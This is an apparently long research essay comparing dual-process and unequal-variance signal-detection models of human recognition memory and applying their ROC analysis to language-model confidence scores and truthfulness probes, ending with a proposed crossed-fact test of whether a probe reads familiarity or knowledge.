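The dual-process and unequal-variance models predict hit rates within 0.04 of each other at false-alarm rates between 1% and 80%. With 100 studied words, a hit rate of 0.57 has a standard error of about 0.05, so one person's answers could not distinguish the models in this range. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the dual-process model predicts nearly twice the hit rate of the unequal-variance model. But measuring a rate that low takes thousands of new words, and each student in the 2001 experiment saw 100.

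The same difference appears in the slope of the z-ROC. The unequal-variance model has a constant slope of 0.70. The dual-process model's slope rises with the false-alarm rate, from 0.19 between 0.1% and 1% to 0.51 between 1% and 10%, 0.81 between 10% and 50%, and 0.93 between 50% and 90%. Psychologists call this a U-shaped z-ROC, although the line never falls on the left.

Both models also fit the students' ratings. The dual-process model (R = 0.40, d′ = 1.25) and the unequal-variance model (μ = 2.16, σ = 1.6) each come within about 0.04 of all five hit rates. The equal-variance model does not come within 0.05 of all five for any value of d′.

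### Predicting the curve from process dissociation

Both models can fit a curve after the fact, so Yonelinas tried to predict its shape in advance. In the first of the 1994 experiments, six people (Yonelinas and five graduate students) studied two lists of 10 or 30 words each, one after the other. They then rated from 1 to 6 how sure they were that a word had been in the first list, or in the second. Each question served as an inclusion test for the words of one list and an exclusion test for those of the other, so Yonelinas could estimate R and F by process dissociation.

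For the short lists, people accepted 78% of the words on the inclusion test and 22% on the exclusion test, which gives R = .56 and F = .50. They also accepted 9% of the new words, which puts the threshold at c = 1.34. Since F = .50, the familiarity of old words exceeds that threshold half of the time, so d′ is also 1.34. Yonelinas then put R and d′ into the dual-process formula and calculated the hit rate at each of the other observed false-alarm rates, which gave a predicted slope and intercept for the z-ROC. The intercept is z(hits) where the false-alarm rate is 50%, and it is higher when people distinguish old from new words better.

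The second experiment used lists of 6 or 18 words and added an ordinary recognition test, in which participants judged only whether a word had been in either list. In the third experiment, 16 students saw each pair of words for one or three seconds.

| Condition | R | Slope, predicted | Slope, observed | Intercept, predicted | Intercept, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, 10 words per list | .56 | .64 | .57 | 1.70 | 1.60 |
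| Experiment 1, 30 words per list | .40 | .76 | .74 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Experiment 2, 6 words per list (ordinary recognition) | .62 | .64 | .53 | 1.93 | 1.88 |
| Experiment 2, 18 words per list (ordinary recognition) | .39 | .73 | .71 | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| Experiment 3, one second | .10 | .86 | .79 | .66 | .65 |
| Experiment 3, three seconds | .22 | .81 | .80 | .97 | .98 |

Shorter lists raised the intercept and lowered the slope, as the model predicts when recollection improves and familiarity changes little. Longer study raised the intercept but barely changed the slope. The dual-process model can also explain this, because R and familiarity both rose and their effects on the slope roughly cancelled. A constant slope therefore doesn't mean recollection was constant. In one of Yonelinas's hypothetical examples, R rises from .33 to .50 and d′ from 0.42 to 0.94, but the slope stays at about .79.

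The close match in intercepts gives the model only limited support. In the first and third experiments, Yonelinas predicted the inclusion curve from estimates that already used one point on that curve, so the prediction had to pass through that point. The slopes are a better test, and so is the ordinary recognition curve in the second experiment, which came from separate trials. For that curve, the model predicted the direction of the change but overestimated the slope for short lists by .11.

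Longer lists may also have reduced familiarity more than Yonelinas suggests. In the first experiment, F was .50 for both list lengths, but people accepted 14% of new words after the longer lists, more than after the shorter ones. So familiarity measured as d′ fell by about a fifth, from 1.34 to 1.08, while R fell by 29%.

Yonelinas also calculated R and F separately at each confidence level. The familiarity curves were nearly symmetrical, with z-ROC slopes of .91 to 1.00. R stayed roughly constant in the third experiment, as expected if recollection does not depend on the threshold. In the first two, it fell at the strictest and loosest thresholds, possibly because the inclusion and exclusion scores there were close to 0 or 1. These results support the model's assumptions, but the process dissociation procedure used to calculate them already assumes that recollection and familiarity are independent.

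### One variable signal

The unequal-variance model can fit the list-length results by letting σ vary. Slopes of .57 and .74 correspond to σ of about 1.75 and 1.35. The model doesn't predict these values, but it can fit them without an all-or-none process.

Wixted and Stretch argue in *In Defense of the Signal Detection Interpretation of Remember/Know Judgments* (2004) that the single signal could be the sum of recollection and familiarity. If both vary from word to word, the sum can vary more for old words than for new ones, which would explain why σ is greater than 1. Wixted developed this position in *Dual-process theory and signal-detection theory of recognition memory* (2007), where he wrote that studies directly comparing the two models almost unanimously favoured signal detection. On this view, fitting the dual-process model to a curve does not measure recollection, because no individual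 answer comes from one process alone.

Another explanation for the larger variance is that study strengthens some words more than others, perhaps because attention wanders. Spanton and Berry (2020), in *The unequal variance signal-detection model of recognition memory*, point out that researchers had yet to verify any psychological explanation of this kind. In the worked example, where σ = 1.43, study would have to add an average of 1.68 to a word's strength, with a standard deviation of about 1.02. If those additions were normally distributed and independent of a word's earlier strength, studying would, oddly, weaken about 5% of the words.

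Tests of source memory, in which people report where or how they met an item, provide a more direct argument against all-or-none recollection. *Recollection Is a Continuous Process* reports that accuracy on these tests rose gradually with confidence. If recollection either succeeded or failed completely, highly confident answers should be accurate and all others should be at chance.

But people may also spread all-or-none memories over several confidence levels. In *Forgetting tracked by recognition of pictures*, Laming (2021) argues that people judge each picture relative to the one before, so even a picture they retrieve from memory may not get the highest rating. The argument uses data from 33 people who saw 1,000 pictures and took ten tests over about four months.

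Suppose people retrieve 40% of the old pictures and guess about the rest, and their false-alarm rates are .05, .15 and .30 at the three strictest thresholds. If every retrieved picture gets the highest rating, the hit rates are .43, .49 and .58, and the ROC is a straight line. If half the retrieved pictures get the highest rating and a quarter get each of the next two ratings, the hit rates are .23, .39 and .58. The ROC now curves, as it would if memory were graded, although retrieval is still all-or-none.

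### Tests beyond the ratings

Researchers can test the models further by asking the same people to choose between items. If someone sees one old and one new item and picks the stronger, both models predict that the share of correct choices equals the AUROC. That share is 83% for both models in the worked example, so it cannot distinguish them on its own. Jang, Wixted and Huber, in *Testing Signal-Detection Models of Yes/No and Two-Alternative Forced-Choice Recognition Memory*, found that the unequal-variance model best accounted for both kinds of test at once. They also tested a mixture model, in which old items come from two normal distributions with different means.

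*Recognition Receiver Operating Characteristic Asymmetry* (Dobbins, 2023) reached the opposite conclusion by having people pick out the new item among three. With two old items and one new one, the worked example again gives almost the same prediction for both models, about 72% correct. But their predictions diverge as the ROC becomes more asymmetrical. Raising R from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the prediction to 79%, because people can rule out any item they recollect. Raising σ from 1.43 to 2 lowers it to 62%, because old items more often seem weaker than the new one.

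In two experiments, Dobbins estimated the models' parameters from ordinary old/new recognition and used them to predict these choices. The results matched the dual-process predictions. This is better evidence than another close fit to a curve, because the models make opposite predictions from the same asymmetry. The results count against treating the extra variance as noise, but they don't prove that recollection is all-or-none, since a graded signal could also carry more information about some old items.

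### Evidence from curved z-ROCs

A U-shaped z-ROC contradicts the unequal-variance model, which predicts a straight line. In 1999 Glanzer, Kim and colleagues argued that z-ROCs were too straight for the dual-process model. Only two of the nine experiments they examined had a significant U shape. Yonelinas (1999) replied in *Recognition Memory ROCs and the Dual-Process Signal-Detection Model* by fitting both models directly to the average curves from four of those experiments. The dual-process model explained 99.91% of the variance and the unequal-variance model 99.97%. Yonelinas concluded that ordinary recognition tests could not decide between the two models.

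Random answers can hide a U shape in the z-ROC. If people choose 5% of their ratings at random on a six-point scale, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% becomes about 0.9%, while a hit rate of 31% hardly changes. This shifts the leftmost point to the right and can bend the curve downwards.

Random ratings can produce a U-shaped z-ROC, depending on how people use the scale, although Yonelinas argued that noise could not do this under the unequal-variance model. Suppose someone's memory follows the equal-variance model with d′ = 2.5, the five thresholds are evenly spaced from 1.05 to 1.45, and a tenth of the ratings are random. The slope of the z-ROC then rises from about 0.75 between the two leftmost points to 1.34 between the two rightmost. A U shape therefore does not prove recollection when people may be rating carelessly. A probe always gives the same score for the same hidden state, so it does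 not add this kind of noise.

Yonelinas also looked for conditions in which familiarity should be little help. In associative recognition, people study pairs of words and then have to distinguish the original pairs from rearranged ones. All of the words are familiar, much like the subjects and answers when researchers test a probe on matched true and false statements. If familiarity contributes nothing, d′ is 0 and the dual-process formula becomes

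hits = R + (1 − R) × false alarms

This is a straight line in the ordinary ROC and a clear U in the z-ROC. Yonelinas reports nearly straight ROCs and significantly U-shaped z-ROCs for associative recognition, and similar results for source memory when both sources were equally familiar. These results are hard to reconcile with a normally distributed signal, but a mixture of well-learned and barely learned pairs could also produce them.

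Patients with amnesia showed the opposite pattern, with ROCs that were curved but symmetrical. The dual-process model explains this as familiarity without recollection. However, the curves of Laming's healthy participants also became more symmetrical as they forgot the pictures, so the symmetry could be due to weak memory. Weak memory doesn't always produce symmetrical curves, though. In Yonelinas's third experiment, students had weak memory for words they saw for one second (an intercept of only .65), but the curve was still asymmetrical (a slope of .79).

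More recent studies have applied the same models to working memory, which holds information for a few seconds. Hawkins, Venezia and colleagues (2024), in *Recollection and familiarity support auditory working memory*, asked people whether two sounds were the same. People detected changes in syllables better than changes in pitch or location, and in the fitted model this difference came from recollection alone. When the sounds were brief tones masked by noise, the estimated contribution of recollection disappeared. Hawkins and colleagues take the asymmetry of a working-memory ROC as a sign of recollection and its curvature as a sign of familiarity. But they acknowledge that the unequal-variance model usually produces similar curves and leads to similar conclusions, and that its extra variance could reflect two processes.

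In *Variable Stimuli and Tests Generate Variable Confidence*, Brady, Chung and colleagues (2025) challenge the inference of recollection from confidence ratings in working-memory tasks. Under the dual-process model, many highly confident answers are direct evidence of an all-or-none process. As their title suggests, differences between stimuli and between tests can also make confidence vary.

### When recollection helps reject an item

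So far, recollection has only helped people accept old items. It can also help them reject new ones. Norris and Yonelinas (2026), in *Memory’s double take*, showed people five coloured squares and then a second set. In one test, people judged whether any square had changed, and in the other whether any square had stayed the same. Someone who remembers that a square was a different shade of blue can confidently report a change. The model therefore needs two recollection probabilities:

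hits = R₁ + (1 − R₁)Φ(d′ − c)

false alarms = (1 − R₂)Φ(−c)

R₁ is the chance of recollecting that an item is a repeat, and R₂ is the chance of recollecting something that shows it is not. A larger R₁ raises the left end of the curve. A larger R₂ moves the right end left, because some changed items will never seem to be repeats, however loose the threshold. Norris and Yonelinas found that R₂ was higher when people looked for changes, and R₁ was higher when they looked for repeats. People also reported whether they had perceived a specific change or repeat or had only sensed one, and their reports agreed with these estimates.

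When rejection depends more on recollection than acceptance does, the slope of the z-ROC can exceed 1. *Change detection and repetition detection reflect functionally distinct forms* reports an average slope of 1.81 when people compared whole sets of squares, and 0.85 when they judged whether a single colour had appeared. In the unequal-variance model, a slope of 1.81 would mean that the changed sets varied more than the repeated ones. *Greater target or lure variability?* (Chen, Heathcote and colleagues, 2023) describes the opposite pattern, greater variability among old items, as almost universal in recognition memory, with exceptions in one short-term memory task and one study of eyewitness memory.

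If R₁ and R₂ are equal, the ROC is symmetrical even though recollection contributes to both kinds of answer. The same could happen with a truthfulness probe, because a model that has learned where Obama was born can use that fact both to accept "Honolulu" and to reject "Chicago". A slope of 1 would therefore not show that a probe reads only familiarity.

### Many explanations for one shape

An asymmetrical ROC does rule out the equal-variance model, but not every model with one signal and a constant spread. *Extreme-Value Signal Detection Theory for Recognition Memory* replaces the normal distribution with a skewed one, called the Gumbel distribution for minima, and lets study shift it by an amount g′. The whole curve then has a simple form:

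hits = (false alarms)ᵏ, where k = e^(−g′)

The AUROC is 1/(1 + k), so k = 0.2 gives 0.83, as in the worked example. The hit rate is 0.40 at 1% false alarms and 0.25 at 0.1%, and the second value falls between the dual-process and unequal-variance predictions. The slope of the z-ROC rises from 0.54 on the far left to 0.71 on the right. A single graded signal can therefore produce both an asymmetrical ROC and a slightly U-shaped z-ROC.

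Any ROC curve can come from a single signal. If we replace each item's score with the share of new items that score higher, the new items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the ROC is the cumulative distribution of the old items on this scale. So an ROC cannot show that there is more than one signal, though it can contradict a particular assumption about how a signal is distributed.

If the hit rate stays near 30% as the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1%, then about three in ten old items score higher than almost every new one. Recollection could explain this, but so could a mixture of strong and weak items. Suppose a probe reads only association strength. The 30% of true statements with the strongest associations score, on average, five standard deviations above the false statements, and the other 70% average one standard deviation above. The hit rate is then 0.36 at 1% false alarms and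 0.30 at 0.1%, almost exactly as in the dual-process example, and the AUROC is again 0.83. A probe that reads only association strength can therefore produce a raised left end of the ROC curve that looks like all-or-none knowledge.

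## ROC curves measured in language models

Researchers can draw an ROC curve for a language model much as they do for a person, if the model produces a graded score. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) used the log-probability of the model's own answer, which measures fluency, so its curves describe the model's output, not a hidden-state probe. The two can perform differently. On associated errors, Cheang and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.49 for the answer's probability and 0.69 for their probe.

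### Slopes from 224,000 answers

The score is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity with the sign reversed.

Cacioli asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, each at seven temperatures (settings for how randomly a model picks its next token). Correct answers replace old items on the curve and wrong answers replace new ones, so a z-ROC slope below 1 means that the scores of correct answers vary more than those of wrong answers.

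Two conclusions from an earlier analysis of 168,000 of these answers, from the first three models, have not held up. The first was that slopes are below 1, as all of them were in that analysis. The second was that instruction tuning seemed to make the scores of correct answers unusually variable, because the two instruction-tuned models had slopes below the human figure of about 0.8. The table gives the slopes at temperature 1, on TriviaQA unless marked.

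| Model | Earlier analysis | New bins, old labels | New bins, corrected labels | Same, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | – | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.78 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.30 |

The order of the models is the same in every column, but the base model's slope rose from well below 1 in the earlier analysis to well above 1 in the later one. Most of that change probably comes from how the scores were binned. The earlier analysis used bins of equal width, whereas the later one used eight bins with equal shares of the answers. A perfectly straight z-ROC would have the same slope wherever the cutoffs fell, so the change suggests that the scores are not normally distributed across their whole range.

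Cacioli finds that straight lines fit the new points well, with R² between 0.988 and 1, and takes this as support for normal distributions. But with so few points, a high R² cannot rule out an all-or-none process. The dual-process example from the discussion of human memory (R = 0.3, d′ = 1) includes such a process and has a curved z-ROC, yet a line fitted at false-alarm rates of 2, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% has an R² of 0.99 and a slope of 0.79.

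The labels were also a problem, because the automatic scorer often rejected a correct answer if it came inside a longer sentence. The earlier analysis put the share of missed matches at 30% and treated the bias as uniform. People who checked 1,200 answers found that the scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Correcting this raised Mistral's measured accuracy on TriviaQA from 43% to 56%. A further check across seven models found that 18% of the answers still labelled wrong after the correction were right.

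The comparison with people is also inexact. In a recognition test, the experimenter picks the lures, while here the wrong answers are the model's own best guesses. Human slopes also vary. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues measured 0.68 for words and 0.88 for faces.

### How temperature changes the curve

In experiments on human perception, changing the rewards for hits and the penalties for false alarms moves people's threshold without changing the evidence they receive. The earlier analysis found that raising a language model's temperature does not do the same, because it also changes which answer the model gives.

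As temperature increased from 0.1 to 2, AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for the base Llama model and from 0.62 to 0.76 for Mistral, while accuracy fell. The models had not learned anything more, and a likely reason for the higher AUROC is that random sampling adds improbable wrong answers, which are easy to detect. For example, suppose the score has an AUROC of 0.70 on a model's usual errors, and a higher temperature makes 30% of the errors so improbable that the AUROC on them is 0.99. If nothing else changes, the overall AUROC rises to 0.79.

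*The Detectability Gap* (2026) divides hallucinations into two kinds and finds that their shares vary substantially between models, which by itself can change a detector's overall AUROC.

With corrected labels, the effect of temperature looks smaller. Cacioli calculated the share of the uncertainty about an answer's correctness that the answer's score removes. At temperature 1, this share ranged from 0.15 for Gemma to 0.30 for the base Llama model. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1, it varied by less than 0.03 in the three instruction-tuned models and by 0.10 in the base model, where it rose as accuracy fell.

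### Fluent errors

Log-probability helps to choose which answers to trust. When Cacioli kept only the highest-scoring half of the base model's answers, accuracy rose from 48% to 74%. However, this compares answers to different questions, where a score can do well without any information about the answers. In Cheang and colleagues' data, page views alone had an AUROC of about 0.81 over all errors. The four models' AUROCs on TriviaQA were similar, between 0.76 and 0.85, so question difficulty, which depends partly on how familiar the subject is, could account for much of what the curves measure.

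Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested whether responses with higher log-probability are more often correct, using Qwen and OLMo models of up to 8 billion parameters. Across the questions of a benchmark, more probable responses were usually more often correct. They then correlated probability with correctness among 32 responses to the same question. These correlations were centred on zero for five of six benchmarks and positive on average for the sixth, a set of mathematics problems. Probability predicted correctness better on questions that the model usually got right than on harder ones.

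These responses could run to thousands of tokens, so their probabilities reflect many choices of wording besides the final answer. The result is therefore more a reason for caution about fluency in general than a measurement of how well fluency separates "Honolulu" from "Chicago".

A forced-decoding test in the earlier analysis of the three models showed a similar problem with short factual answers. In forced decoding, the researcher supplies the answer and records the probability that the model gives each of its tokens. The test compared correct answers from the dataset with wrong answers that the models had produced themselves. Log-probability barely separated the two, and in most conditions the wrong answers scored slightly higher. It clearly separated the same correct answers from random wrong ones, with means 1.7 to 3.4 pooled standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC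 of 0.89 to 0.99 if the scores are normally distributed.

So fluency helps distinguish true answers from random falsehoods, but it is a poor guide when the false answer is one the model was inclined to give. This is partly because a model tends to produce answers to which it assigns high probability, so its errors have been selected for fluency and the dataset's answers have not. The dataset may also word an answer differently from the model, such as "Honolulu, Hawaii, U.S." where the model would write "Honolulu". A fairer test would choose the correct and wrong answers in the same way and match their wording.

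A measure of association strength would reject the random answers as easily as a truth signal would, as with Azaria and Mitchell's random swaps. The earlier analysis therefore goes too far in treating the success with random answers as evidence of a real truth signal masked by the fluency of the models' errors.

### Recombined facts in a prompt

Memory researchers can also give a language model a recognition test. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, put lists of invented objects and locations in the prompt of GPT-4.1 and then asked whether particular pairs had been on the list. The lures recombined the same objects and locations, so every part of a lure was familiar. The score was the log-odds of the answer "old":

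score = log(P(old) / P(new))

Cao and colleagues varied the *fan*, the number of studied pairs in which an item appeared, from 1 to 20. They ran the test five times with new items, for 9,800 test pairs in total.

| | Fan 1 | Fan 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Average score, studied pairs | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Average score, lures | −4.7 | 0 |
| Interquartile range, studied pairs | 3.0 | 2.2 |
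| Interquartile range, lures | 6.1 | 8.8 |

The model kept recognising the studied pairs, but it accepted more false combinations as their parts became more familiar. Cao and colleagues attribute this to a familiarity-like signal that adds up a pair's resemblance to everything on the list. The researchers controlled the exposure themselves, unlike in most studies of popularity.

The lures' scores also varied far more than those of the studied pairs, whereas in human recognition the studied items usually vary more. If the scores were normally distributed, these interquartile ranges would imply z-ROC slopes of about 2 at fan 1 and 4 at fan 20. Chen and colleagues cite exceptions from human short-term memory with slopes above 1, but those reached only 1.1 to 1.3. A steep slope does not show that GPT-4.1 lacks anything like recollection, since a model that can look back at the list may reject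 some lures with certainty and be misled by others, which would spread out the lures' scores.

The results for fan 20 need some caution because the lures at that level must have been made differently from the description. Each level had 20 objects and 20 locations, which can form only 400 pairs, and the study list for fan 20 already contained all of them. However, the false-alarm rate had already begun to rise at fan 3. Accuracy also fell from 0.91 to 0.67 during the test as the prompt filled with earlier test pairs, but the random order kept this from favouring any level of fan.

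The experiment differs from truthfulness probing because it tests memory for a prompt, where the original text is still available to the model, and measures the model's output. But it suggests checking whether a probe's scores for false statements spread upwards when their subjects and answers have each appeared in many other facts.

### Why the slope alone is ambiguous

The ROC curve, like AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores, so taking logarithms or applying a probe's logistic function doesn't change it. These transformations can greatly change the spread of the scores, though. Suppose the log-probabilities of correct and wrong answers are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and the correct ones average 1.5 higher. Converting them to probabilities makes the standard deviation for correct answers e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as large as for wrong ones, but the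 z-ROC slope is still 1.

Dividing an answer's total log-probability by its length can change how answers rank. A two-token answer with a total log-probability of −2 ranks above a four-token answer with −3, but below it after dividing by length (−1 against −0.75). These two measures of the model's confidence can therefore have different ROC curves.

Even with a fixed score, the same slope can have several causes. In one hypothetical case, the score has a standard deviation of 1 in every group, and wrong answers average 0. Of the correct answers, 70% are facts the model recalled, which average 1.5, and 30% are lucky guesses, which average 0 because they look just like wrong guesses. This mixture spreads out the scores of correct answers, and a line fitted at the same seven false-alarm rates as before has a slope of 0.79.

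This slope nearly equals that of the dual-process example and the typical human value, but here a single graded score produced it. Spanton and Berry describe a model of human memory with the same structure, in which people attend to only some of the words they study. They point out that greater variability among old items cannot distinguish this model from the dual-process or unequal-variance model, because all three can produce that variability.

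Suppose instead that all the correct answers average 1.5, while 70% of the errors are unassociated and average 0. The other 30% are associated errors, such as Chicago for Obama's birthplace, which also average 1.5 because the score does not separate them from correct answers. The errors now have the wider spread, and the slope is 1.26. The AUROC is 0.75 in both examples, so it does not distinguish them.

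Mislabelled answers affect the slope in the same way as associated errors. If 18% of the answers marked wrong are really correct, as in the later check of Cacioli's labels, the slope in this example is about 1.2 even if the model makes no associated errors. The base Llama model's slope of 1.18 could therefore come from associated errors, mislabelled answers or both. Mislabelling is less likely to be the main cause, because correcting the labels raised that model's accuracy by five percentage points but left its slope unchanged.

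The effects of the two kinds of mixing on the slope can also cancel out. If 30% of the correct answers are lucky guesses and 30% of the errors are associated, the two groups have the same spread, so the slope returns to 1, while the AUROC falls to 0.64. Someone who looked only at the slope could not distinguish this case from the simplest model, which also has a symmetrical curve but has one uniform group of correct answers and one of errors.

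## How to test whether a probe reads familiarity or knowledge

Each study so far controls for one or two of the signals a probe might read and lets the others vary. The proposed test combines their methods so that researchers could check the same probe for familiarity, association strength, fluency and knowledge. The table shows how a probe would behave if it read only one of these signals.

| Measurement | Subject familiarity | Association strength | Fluency | Knowledge |
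|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, true against unassociated false answers, same subject | 0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| AUROC, true against equally associated false answers, same subject | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| AUROC, truths about unfamiliar subjects against associated falsehoods about familiar ones | below 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Knowledge estimate from process dissociation | 0 | 0 | 0 | above 0 |
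| ROC curve for equally associated answers | diagonal | diagonal | diagonal | above the diagonal |
| Same statement in rarer wording | no change | no change | score falls | no change |
| More training text about the subject, omitting the tested facts | all its scores rise | no change | little change | no change |
| More text linking the subject to one answer in other ways | all its scores rise | scores with that answer rise | may rise slightly | no change |
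| Result that would refute the hypothesis | AUROC above 0.5 within a subject | AUROC above 0.5 on equally associated answers | AUROC above 0.5 at equal log-probability | AUROC of 0.5 on equally associated answers to facts the model knows |

The first row resembles most published test sets and cannot separate association from knowledge, but the second row can. A real probe may read several signals, so refuting a hypothesis shows only that the signal it proposes isn't the whole explanation.

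### Step 1: build statements that only knowledge can separate

Real facts are hard to use in this test because exposure and knowledge rise together. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that, from early in training onwards, OLMo models' recall of a fact was strongly predicted by how often it appeared in their training text. It is therefore hard to find facts that a model recalls reliably about subjects that rarely appear in its training text. Researchers can create such facts by fine-tuning a model on documents about invented people.

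Suppose the documents state that Mira Tolvane was born in Oslo and worked in Lima, and that Jon Addick was born in Lima and worked in Oslo. Combining each person with each relation (born in or worked in) and each city gives eight test statements.

| | born in Oslo | born in Lima | worked in Oslo | worked in Lima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira Tolvane | true | false | false | true |
| Jon Addick | false | true | true | false |

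Tolvane and Oslo appear together in one true statement and one false one. The same holds for every other pairing of person with city, person with relation, and relation with city. A score that only adds up the strengths of these pairings therefore has the same average for true and false statements. To do better, a probe needs information about the combination of person, relation and city, which is what we mean here by knowledge of the fact. A linear probe can only add up what is already in the hidden state, so if it succeeds on new people, the model must have combined the three itself.

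The documents should state each of these facts equally often. To vary familiarity, half of the people could appear in 500 further documents and the other half in five. None of these further documents should mention the cities or the tested relations. Two more kinds of statement are useful later: falsehoods that link a person to a city they never appear with, and truths that the documents state only a few times. The documents should be in random order, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that a model's hidden states encode how recently it trained on a person.

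Fluency is harder to hold constant, because a model that knows a fact usually assigns the true statement a higher probability. If it gives Oslo a probability of 0.9 as Tolvane's birthplace and Lima 0.001, the true statement's natural log probability is higher by ln(0.9/0.001), or 6.8 nats. Keeping only pairs with equal probability would discard the facts the model knows best. Researchers can instead offset the difference by putting the true statement in a rarer wording and the false one in a common wording, with the city last in both.

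Small changes of wording can close a gap of this size. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, replaced one word in sentences from novels with a near-synonym. The original was more probable in over 90% of pairs, by about 0.4 nats per token, or 6.4 nats over 16 tokens. The gap was about the same whether the original had appeared once or a hundred times in the training data, so it reflected word choice rather than memory. If a probe gives rarer wording lower scores, this kind of matching will understate how well it reads knowledge.

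The true and false statements should also have the same number of tokens. In Brzezinka's first dataset, token count alone separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.68.

Next, researchers have to check what the model learned. Asking four questions per fact, as Calderon and colleagues did, is a reasonable standard, but a recall test can miss knowledge. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) asked GPT-4o who wrote 9,108 academic papers. For papers with two citations or fewer, the model almost never named the authors unaided, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 79% after a correction for chance. However, a model could pick the right name through association alone, so only recall under several wordings should count as knowledge. Facts that the model recognises but cannot recall should form a separate group.

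A smaller set of real facts would show whether the results extend beyond fine-tuning. Researchers can count exposure in the public training data of models such as OLMo-2, within limits:

- Exact counts are too low, as Nik Khah points out, because they miss copies with different punctuation or line breaks. A count of zero may also mean that the search failed, so each batch of searches should begin with a sentence known to be in the data.
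- *Counting Clues* (2025) used the same search tool, infini-gram, to count pairs of terms. It finds pairs only within 1,000 tokens of each other, and gives an estimate when either term occurs more than 500,000 times.
- Merullo and colleagues counted pairs within the sequences that the model actually trained on. Searching about two trillion tokens for 10,000 terms took 900 processors about a day.

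None of these counts shows which relation is stated in the text. A high count for Obama and Chicago measures association, so researchers still need the recall questions to establish knowledge.

### Step 2: report AUROC for each cell

The test should report a separate AUROC for each of the four combinations of familiarity (high or low) and type of falsehood (associated or unassociated). It should also report one for truths about unfamiliar people against associated falsehoods about familiar people, because a probe that reads familiarity would tend to rank those falsehoods above the truths.

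Each value should appear beside two baselines. One uses only the number of times the person appeared in training, and the other uses only the statement's log-probability. Both should score close to 0.5 on the crossed statements. If either scores well above 0.5, the matching has failed.

A third baseline is a probe for plausibility. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes to tell likely from unlikely next tokens in non-factual text, then tested them on true and false statements. If a plausibility probe does as well as the truthfulness probe on the crossed statements, the truthfulness probe may be reading plausibility too.

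The model's own answers serve as a positive control. Haller and colleagues gave a model six worked examples, asked whether a statement was correct (A) or incorrect (B), and calculated P(A)/(P(A) + P(B)). If this score separates true from false among the crossed statements and the probe does not, the model has information that the probe misses.

Scores from small cells can be misleading. With 200 true and 200 false statements (the size of Cheang and colleagues' test sets), a probe that detects nothing useful will score between 0.44 and 0.56 in 95% of samples, if the statements are independent. With 1,000 of each, the range narrows to about 0.47 to 0.53. Statements about the same person are not independent, so researchers should calculate confidence intervals by resampling people rather than statements.

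### Step 3: apply process dissociation

A trained probe can't follow inclusion and exclusion instructions, but psychologists have also used process dissociation without them. In the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a colour word appears. Balota describes how Lindsay and Jacoby used words shown in the colour they name as the condition where reading and colour naming give the same answer, and mismatched words as the condition where they give different answers.

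For a probe, association and fact agree when an associated answer is true and conflict when it is false. Let K be the probability that knowledge decides the probe's verdict, and A the probability that the probe accepts an associated answer when knowledge does not decide. Then

accepted, true and associated = K + (1 − K)A

accepted, false and associated = (1 − K)A

If the probe accepts 85% of the true answers and 55% of the false ones, K = 0.85 − 0.55 = 0.30 and A = 0.55/0.70 = 0.79.

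K is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate on matched items, so it describes the probe rather than the model. If the model can recall every fact in the test, a K of 0.30 means the probe uses that knowledge for about three statements in ten. A covers every other reason for accepting an associated answer, including a probe's tendency to accept almost anything.

The unassociated falsehoods measure that tendency. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) used unrelated words for the same purpose when it asked four models whether a word had been in a list. When the models could use only their recurrent state, a compressed summary of the text, they wrongly accepted 45 to 99% of absent words associated with the list. Three of the models accepted at most 10% of unrelated absent words and the fourth accepted 18%, so association caused most of the errors on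 associated words.

*Animacy enhances recollection but not familiarity* (Komar, Mieth and colleagues, 2022) adds guessing to the process dissociation equations. In its second experiment, participants accepted 84% of previously rated words for living things on the inclusion test and 28% on the exclusion test. The uncorrected formula gives a familiarity estimate of 0.64. But participants also accepted 15% of new words on the inclusion test and 12% on the exclusion test, and including guessing in the equations lowers the familiarity estimate to about 0.48. The recollection estimate falls only from 0.56 to 0.54.

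To apply the same correction to a probe, let g be the probability that it accepts an answer when neither knowledge nor association decides. Suppose it accepts 20% of unassociated falsehoods. If knowledge rejects these as often as it rejects associated ones, (1 − K)g = 0.20, so g = 0.20/0.70 = 0.29. The 0.79 then includes both association and guessing:

0.79 = A + (1 − A)g

This gives A = 0.70. K stays at 0.30.

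These estimates rest on three main assumptions. The first is that association is equally strong for true and false answers. The crossed design controls for this in training, and researchers can check it by comparing how often the model names each city in open-ended descriptions of the person.

The second assumption is that knowledge helps the probe accept truths as often as it helps it reject falsehoods. In *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer tested a similar assumption in a model of moral judgement. They let participants skip a dilemma, which gave them enough data to estimate the quantities that the original model treats as equal separately, and found that they differed. Earlier work had found the same problem in process dissociation models of the Stroop task and of racial bias.

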